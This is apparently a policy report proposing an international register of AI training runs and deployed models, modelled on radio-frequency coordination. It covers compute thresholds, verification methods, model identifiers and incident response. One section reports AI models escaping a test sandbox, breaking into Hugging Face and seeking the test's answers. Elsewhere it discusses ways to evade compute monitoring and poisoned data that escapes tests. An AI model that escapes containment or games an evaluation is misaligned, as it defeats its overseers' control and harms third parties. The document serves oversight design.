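A register with a threshold of 10^26, used in both the 2023 US order and California's law, would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models. A threshold of 10^25 would have caught more of them, but "considerably less" doesn't show how many. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26, because the claim covered only "most" models. Even so, outsiders had been far off. Kaplan says that public estimates have typically been too high, and Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 for one family of Claude models.

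The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6^t

A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. Meanwhile, the largest runs may keep growing. *Certified Safe* puts their growth up to 2024 at more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a record of 10^26 would become 6.4 × 10^27 in three years.

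A fixed threshold of 10^26 would then be 64 times too low to single out the largest runs and 216 times too high to catch every model with today's frontier capabilities. States could adjust it, but they would have to choose between raising and lowering it. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only a few systems, which suits a government that wants to watch the leading companies. A government worried about a particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, would need the threshold to fall, which would gradually bring many small developers onto the register.

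The sixfold estimate does not apply equally to all developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A small laboratory may therefore not get the full gain that a leading company measures, so states shouldn't divide the threshold by six every year.

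Lower thresholds also meet political resistance. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November 2026 to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that the costs could fall on smaller developers and favor richer ones. His objection is a serious one to mandatory testing, but weaker against a declaration that a company could complete in an afternoon.

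### What counts as one run

Even with the right threshold, the office would need rules for counting operations. Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because a developer can keep adding it to an existing model. Suppose Zenda uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and then 10^25 for each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. None of the four stages reaches 10^26, but the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26. California's law adds later training to the original run, and an international register could do the same. A notice would be due before the stage that took the total over the threshold.

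The second stage can change a model a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Lower loss is better. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives several cases in which loss was a poor guide to capability:

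| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four and still scored below o1 and o3. Kaplan also warns that a developer can alter its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests the model, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so an office couldn't compare figures across companies. Total compute at least includes both stages of training.

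Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to count. If Zenda used ZM-4's answers to train a small model with 10^24 operations, the small model might gain much of ZM-4's ability but stay far below any likely threshold. Adding ZM-4's compute to the total would catch it, but also every business that trained a modest model on a chatbot's answers. Under the draft notice, developers instead state which earlier models contributed. That works for large runs but leaves small distilled models out of the register.

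A developer can also divide a run among data centres. The office would have to add up the compute used for each model across all sites, because otherwise a large run could be split so that each site stayed below the threshold. If the sites were in several countries, the developer's home government could file one notice and the host governments could confirm the chips on their territory. Satellite networks already work partly like this, since one administration files for a system whose earth stations may be in many countries.

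A megahertz is the same on every transmitter, but 10^26 operations could mean different amounts of training depending on the number format. Chips can run faster by using less precise numbers. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, whereas older chips were usually twice as fast.

### Other triggers

A register could avoid some of these difficulties by deciding who must file instead of which run is large enough. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot measure, lists several signs of a large developer:

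- a market value above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
- more than 500 employees working on AI
- a training run above 10^26 operations.

According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, a company would also have to control systems above a capability threshold set by a new state commission.

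A company can't escape a developer-level trigger, such as a revenue or market value threshold, by training more efficiently. This kind of trigger also allows reports on everything the developer does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three company-wide measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. But a financial threshold would miss a military laboratory, which has no revenue or market value, and a small company that had found a much cheaper way to train.

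Chips are easier to count than research spending. A rule could cover anyone who controls more than 10,000 advanced chips, including governments. It would take 10,000 of Zenda's chips 290 days to complete 10^26 operations, so the rule would cover most owners able to do a run of that size within a year. But it would also cover companies that only rent out chips or run other people's models.

A capability trigger is closest to what governments care about, but it comes too late for advance notice. It may also be getting less reliable, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Test results would be more useful as updates. If ZM-4 showed an unexpected ability halfway through its run, Ruritania could report it then.

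The best combination is probably to require filings from anyone who has either many chips or a large research budget, and have them list every run above a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP. Small developers would have nothing to file, which answers much of Sacks's objection, and the threshold could be several times too high and still cover the leading companies. This rule would still miss a small group with a cheap and dangerous method.

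### Checking a declared run

Outsiders can't detect a training run directly, as they can a radio signal, so anyone checking a declaration has to rely on indirect signs or the developer's cooperation.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Owners with enough chips for a large run | Smuggled chips, and what a registered chip is computing |
| Usage reports and tests of random chips | Chips that are busy when the owner reports them idle | The difference between training a model and serving customers |
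| Electricity monitoring | A large site working at full load | A run divided among small sites or mixed with other work |
| Inspection | Missing or altered chips, and activity that doesn't match the reports | Sites that inspectors do not know about or cannot enter |
| Embedded evaluators | The purpose of a run, and skipped safety tests | Work that the company hides or carries out elsewhere |

Belfield describes a remote test in which auditors would send a computing problem to a random chip. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with something else. The auditors would learn nothing about the work itself, which protects the company's secrets but also means they couldn't tell training from ordinary use. Inspectors could then visit and compare the usage reports with the hardware.

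Shavit's earlier proposal would give inspectors more to find. During training, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the numbers it was adjusting, and the developer would have to show which declared run had produced it. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of a company's chips worked on a hidden run, and inspectors chose n at random, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

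1 − (1 − f)^n

If a company had 100,000 registered chips and used 10,000 of them on a hidden run, inspectors who sampled 30 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from the run. If the run used only 1,000 chips, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent. These figures assume that the owner can't tamper with the records and that every chip is registered. Inspectors would not detect a run on a separate stock of chips that a government had left unregistered.

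Electricity use is harder to hide at the largest scale. Belfield cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, which might be possible by 2030, would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Zenda's ZM-4 run is far smaller, but it would need 105 megawatts if each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, and a power company would certainly notice that. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period would need 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts, which is less power than many ordinary data centres use.

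Kaplan's figures matter for verification as well as for thresholds. If a dangerous model needs only a small cluster, someone could train one outside the monitored sites. The commenter backslashN considered the figures very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, especially Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in training methods while governments monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed.

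Nesov's reply was more cautious. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and newer methods were three times as efficient, training a copy would still take 10^26. These numbers are guesses, but the point is sound. Monitoring remains useful as long as dangerous models need more compute than people can easily hide, though nobody knows how long that will be.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can learn things that no chip record contains. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early result of such access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR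 found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least knew which findings they had to accept without seeing the evidence.

A foreign government might not be willing to do that. METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratories. Evaluators could strengthen a national system whose results the government reported abroad, but other governments would still need a way to check the report.

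Even national systems have been slow to require outside checks. California legislators met objections to the state's frontier AI bill by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, according to a September 2025 Assembly analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting law as trusting companies to disclose their practices and empowering government bodies to verify what they say. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that would go further, with independent testing and verification at every stage, including training. If California adopted them, its officials could confirm much of a notice like Zenda's before sending it to anyone else.

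### Keeping plans confidential

Radio coordination depends on publication, because other governments need a satellite's details to calculate interference. Governments don't need details of each other's training runs to protect their own, and publishing Zenda's notice in advance would expose its plans to competitors and spies. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those redactions concerned research already under way, and a company would probably guard its future plans at least as closely.

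States could let the office keep notices confidential. Its staff could still check the arithmetic, follow up missing reports and warn governments about an unusual run. But the office would then hold the plans of every leading laboratory, which would make it a valuable target for espionage. Governments would also have to trust staff from rival countries, and couldn't easily tell whether the office was doing its job.

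Delayed publication harms developers less, because old plans are less useful to a competitor. If the office published Zenda's notice a year after the run ended, in August 2029, rivals would learn about methods and hardware that Zenda had probably replaced. Researchers could compare the notice with the released model and with electricity records. Companies already publish some information of this kind. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan answered with Anthropic's. But they chose what to release and when, and a rule would remove that choice. Delay also means nobody outside the office gets a warning while the run can still be stopped.

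A sealed commitment lets a developer fix the contents of its declaration without revealing them. Zenda would put the notice and a long random number through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any document into a short fingerprint, and send only the fingerprint to the office. When Zenda later revealed the notice and the random number, anyone could repeat the calculation and would get a different fingerprint if the notice had been changed.

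Without the random number, a rival could work out the contents of a notice by trying every plausible combination. If there were 1,000 possible amounts of compute, 365 start dates and 100 sites, a laptop could quickly test all 36.5 million combinations.

Sealing proves that Zenda wrote the notice before the run and hasn't altered it, but not that the notice is true. Zenda could also submit several contradictory notices and later reveal the one that suited it, so the office would have to number them and require Zenda to open them all eventually. The arrival of a fingerprint would suggest that a run was coming, so every large developer could send one on the first day of each month, whether or not it had anything to declare.

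The three methods work better together. Zenda would give the full notice to Ruritania's government and a fingerprint to the international office. Inspectors could require Zenda to open a few randomly chosen notices, then compare them with the chips at the site. The office would publish the rest after a year. For advance warning, Ruritania could announce only that a company on its territory would start a run above 10^26 operations within three months. This would reveal fairly little in the United States, where several companies could be responsible, but it would identify the company in a country with only one large developer.

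## Registering deployed models

ZM-4 finishes training in August 2028, and in November Zenda begins selling access to it. Secrecy now matters less because customers know that the model exists and can try it, but it becomes more important to establish which model an entry covers. A radio station is supposed to match its notice until its government files a change, whereas Zenda will alter ZM-4 within weeks, and other companies will build it into their own products. A register needs a rule for deciding whether Zenda's customers and these companies are all still using the model in the entry.

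### What counts as one model

A product name is a poor identifier because a developer can keep the name while changing the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, but its release notes list ten releases under that name in nineteen months (Abraham and Bucknall, *Silent Updates*, 2026).

The weights are a better starting point, since a hash identifies them exactly. Replicate, a company that runs models for other businesses, already gives each version a hash, so anyone who has tested a version can later confirm that the files are the same. But developers also add standing instructions (the system prompt), filters that block some answers, and tools such as web search. Changing these can alter a model's behaviour without changing its hash. An entry therefore needs both the hash of the weights and a dated record of the settings the developer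 offers them with.

Developers would have to keep that record during training, because random variation makes a training run impossible to repeat exactly. For this reason, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats the original log as the only authoritative account of how a set of weights was produced. Keeping the record need not be a burden. The engineers who retrained DeepSeek's V4 models for *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) stored a manifest beside each set of weights, which let them swap versions behind one service name without losing track of them.

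It is harder to decide how to register fine-tuned copies. Suppose a hospital group in Graustark trains ZM-4 a little further on medical notes, using 10^22 operations. The copy has a new hash, although it is still mostly Zenda's work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For ZM-4 that would be 10^26 operations, 10,000 times what the hospital group used. This threshold spares small businesses a lot of paperwork, but even a little fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

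The threshold also applies only to those other than the original developer. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the original developer's later training always counts as part of the same model, so Zenda could double ZM-4's training compute without creating a new model. A register would work better if it were based on behaviour. A copy offered to the public could have a short entry linked to ZM-4's, and need a full entry only if it did markedly worse on agreed tests.

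If Zenda silently changes a filter every Tuesday, the hash stays the same and its software adds a line to the settings record, but an outsider can't tell whether the record is true. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned identifiers, yet only two published a list showing which version each product name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one described in the safety report. These findings rest on one rater's scores, and a co-author audited the evidence. An office that wanted more than the developer's word would need the right to compare hashes on the developer's servers.

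Anyone can download and change an open-weight model, so it is not obvious who should file the changed versions. People fine-tune these models, merge them with others, or quantize them, which means storing their numbers less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware. Altering a single weight produces a different hash, so hashes can show that two files are identical but not that they are related. Developers can train a model to leave a hidden watermark in its output, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that these watermarks can become undetectable after such changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes newer methods for inferring whether one model was fine-tuned from another. These might let an investigator trace a copy back to ZM-4, but not to the person who changed it. The register could therefore cover the original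 files and any version that a company offers as a service, but not other modified copies.

The last difficulty is registering a model that is sold inside many products. A legal research tool, a toy and a telephone helpline may all run on ZM-4, and one entry could cover them if each product quoted the entry's number. Resellers complicate this because the name they use may not identify the original release. *CertClaim* (2026), a study of how to check which model a coding service runs, treats the two as separate identifiers. Two hosts can also run the same weights differently. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Each host should therefore record its own settings under ZM-4's entry.

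Registering AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, would be a mistake. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that offers to speed up a user's home internet connection. When the user agrees, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Months later, investigators find that one of these agents had entered a defence contractor's network, but some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which was responsible.

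Administrations don't notify ships' radios individually either, but No. 15.1 of ITU's Radio Regulations generally forbids any station to transmit without identifying itself. Agents could similarly carry an identifier that quotes the model's registration number. Several schemes could supply one:

- *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry of AI systems that write scientific papers, which records the model, its version and a verified human operator.
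- Version 1.0 of A2A, a standard for communication between agents, came out in March 2026 and specifies "agent cards", according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).
- *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running agent, so that investigators can tell identical ones apart.
- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that agents' operators can generate cryptographically, with no central issuer.

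An international office would then only have to number the models.

### When an update needs a new finding

Under No. 11.43B, a changed radio assignment can keep its original date if the change does not make interference more likely. The Bureau also enters the date of the new notice, so anyone can see that the assignment changed.

In an AI register without a queue, keeping a finding could be more useful than keeping a date, because the developer would not have to repeat its tests. The counterpart rule might let an updated model keep its finding if it still meets the conditions of its entry and its results on the agreed safety tests are no more than a stated margin worse than those of the version on which the finding was based.

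The last part of that rule matters most. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and each weekly update makes ZM-4 comply with an additional 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests. Each update would pass if compared with the previous week's version, yet after a year the model would comply with an additional 26 per cent of dangerous requests. Comparing each update with the version originally tested would catch the problem in the third week.

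Some margin is unavoidable because test results vary by chance. If ZM-4 complied with 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests in November and 13 in December, the difference would be almost no evidence that the model had changed.

Nobody could run a full set of tests every week, so the rule also needs less demanding checks. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, requires only a logged disclosure. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the developer updates its documentation. A substantial change in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, requires a full re-evaluation. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and acknowledge that developers may tune their models to a known set of prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Testers could reduce this risk by rotating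 the prompts and keeping some secret.

The triggers would still be better than leaving the decision to developers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a review of EU and American rules, notes that the EU requires a new assessment when the capabilities of a general-purpose model in its systemic-risk class change materially, but lets the provider decide what counts as material.

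### Tests in place of interference calculations

The Bureau calculates probable interference with agreed formulas, and another engineer can reproduce the result without seeing the satellite. Someone has to run an AI model on a set of tasks to see what it does, so a model register would have to use evaluations instead of formulas.

An evaluation can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is not. The model might have succeeded with a more skilled tester, a better prompt or an extra tool. Poisoned training data can also introduce harmful behaviour that standard tests do not detect, according to a survey cited in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

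Complex tests are also hard to run consistently. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test how well AI agents do research and programming. Both need a lot of computing power and careful choices of method. The strongest models may also soon score too highly for the results to distinguish them, whereas a formula for radio interference remains usable as satellites improve.

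The results may also come from a different version than the one deployed. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match these names to the dated versions that programmers use. Anthropic came closest to naming a fixed version, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. Outsiders may need permission to run their own tests, since six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, which a register would need before it could treat other governments' results as evidence.

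Even a perfect test would measure a model's abilities, not the harm it would cause. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it, and no agreed formula predicts which use will matter more in Graustark. A finding should therefore be narrower than its radio equivalent, confirming only that a named laboratory ran specified tests on a specified version and that the results were within agreed limits. It should probably also expire after a year, because testers keep discovering better ways to bring out what a model can do.

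### Three grades of entry

With findings of this kind, a register could include models without endorsing them, as the radio register does with stations. Suppose Ruritania's laboratory finds ZM-4 within every limit. Freedonia accepts the result, but Graustark's testers report that the model gave too much help with an attack on a water plant's controls. Ruritania insists on registration, so the office records ZM-4 and names Graustark as objecting. A group of Ruritanian volunteers then releases a large, untested model, which the office records for information only.

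| | Agreed tests passed | Recorded over a named objection | For information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ZM-4, if Graustark had accepted the results | ZM-4 with Graustark's objection | The volunteers' model |
| Do other states accept the test results? | Yes, unless they publish new evidence | Yes, except the objecting state | There are none to accept |
| What do they owe before blocking the model? | Notice and reasons, except in an emergency | The same. The objecting state has already given its reasons. | Nothing |
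| When must the filing state act? | When another state shows that the model is causing serious harm | The same, and at once if the harm named in the objection occurs | On any credible report of harm |

The labels and remarks would transfer easily from radio, but registration would give much weaker rights. Nobody would have to design other models around ZM-4, so states would have to create a benefit for registering, and the most natural one is accepting one another's tests. States would probably not give up the power to block a foreign model, so the table includes only a duty to give notice and reasons.

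Objections would also be harder to judge. Graustark's objection to a satellite rests on its own recorded assignments, and the Bureau can calculate whether they are at risk. But Graustark might object to a model because a rival's company made it. The office could limit such objections by recording only those that cite an agreed test and a result another laboratory could repeat. A government that disliked ZM-4's political answers could still ban the model at home, but its objection would not appear in the entry.

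Companies would advertise a favourable finding as proof of safety. Calling the top grade "agreed tests passed" would help a little. The lowest grade may be the most useful, because it would record an untested model and its developer's contact details without anyone vouching for the model.

### Reporting harm and stopping it

A victim has to know which model caused the harm before the register can help. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July (Bailey, 2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken in while taking a test of hacking ability. The models had escaped from the test environment and searched for the test's answers.

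According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. The link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace such agents. An authorised body, such as the police, plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, for example a made-up reference number in an email. The agent passes the phrase to its model. The body then asks the companies that host models to search their logs for the phrase within a short period, and a match identifies the customer's account. A criminal could strip out odd phrases, so a second version relies on content the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. The method worked almost perfectly in their tests when nobody tried to evade it.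 It does not work on a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

A register could make this faster by giving investigators an emergency contact for every company that hosts a registered model. The Bureau does something similar for shortwave radio. When an administration can't find the source of interference, the Bureau asks monitoring stations in other countries to help and combines their reports.

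Once the source is known, the complaint could go from government to government, as it does in radio. A government that learns one of its stations may be causing interference must acknowledge the report by the quickest means available. The acknowledgement does not count as accepting responsibility, so the government has no legal reason to delay it. For ZM-4, Graustark would write to Ruritania, and Ruritania would direct Zenda to act.

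Existing AI deadlines mostly cover reporting. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These deadlines are reasonable for explaining an incident, but an agent can do a lot of damage in two days. The duty to stop ongoing harm should start as soon as Zenda has a credible report. Zenda could suspend one account, switch off a tool or restore an earlier version, and explain the incident afterwards.

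Other hosts would have to act too. Anthropic withdrew its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That was an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency the same gap would leave a harmful model running. Ruritania would need to alert the government of every country with a registered host. None of these steps would determine who pays for the damage, and *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

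A developer cannot fulfil a duty to stop once it has released a model's weights. The Radio Regulations require satellites to carry equipment that lets the operator switch off their transmissions remotely, and Starlink can disable its terminals from a distance. A developer has no such control over a file that 50,000 people have downloaded. It can remove the official copy, ask hosting sites to do the same and warn likely victims, but the downloaded copies still work, even on computers with no internet connection. The tests for open-weight models therefore have to come before release. A promise to act on reports of harm is enough to get a non-conforming radio station into the Master Register, but a developer could do little to keep that promise after releasing the weights.

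### Models that stay inside the company

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had reduced its refusals of hacking requests. Another was a more capable research prototype that was "never intended for public release". OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident. A register of products on sale would have had no entry for the prototype, and its entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have described the settings used in the test.

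Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that made it. Some internally deployed models count as deployed in this report's sense because staff outside the development team use them, but a register triggered by public release would miss them. They may be the most important models to register. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has access. Staff may also run these systems with fewer safeguards and let them edit the company's code or start new training runs.

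Kwon and Casper explain why regulators find internal use hard to see. A public product leaves traces in user reports, news coverage and outside research, but an internal model leaves none unless the company discloses it. Engineers can also change an internal model continuously because no customers are asking for a stable version. Some duties in California's law apply only if a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that threshold. In Europe, it is unsettled whether the AI Act applies to internal models at all, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against.

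A register could deal with this by changing what triggers an entry. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models, whether or not the public can also use them. They would have developers disclose which public models these are related to, what tasks they do, and whether they run for minutes or days without human direction. The most sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Zenda could file a confidential entry with Ruritania on the day ZM-4 first wrote code for its successor, which might be months before November. Other governments would learn little from the entry and would have to trust Ruritania to check it.

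### Where to begin

A register could most easily start with deployed models. Anyone can open an application and ask for its registration number, so people would notice omissions much as they do with satellites. The EU and China already require some form of filing around release. Developers would also have fewer secrets to protect, since seven of the nine in Abraham and Bucknall's sample already publish measured safety results.

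However, a model registered only at release may already have caused harm. *Certified Safe* argues for oversight from early development onwards, partly because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test. After the day of release, nobody can prevent copies of open weights from spreading.

The case for registering deployed models first is stronger if it is only about the order of work. An office could learn to handle hashes, settings records and disputed tests using mostly public information, so its mistakes would expose few secrets. It should add internal models soon after, and open-weight models need a different deadline from the outset, perhaps 60 days before release. The register should also link each entry to the declaration of the training run behind it. If ZM-4's run ended in August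 2028 and no model had appeared a year later, the office could ask Ruritania whether Zenda had abandoned the model or was using it in-house.
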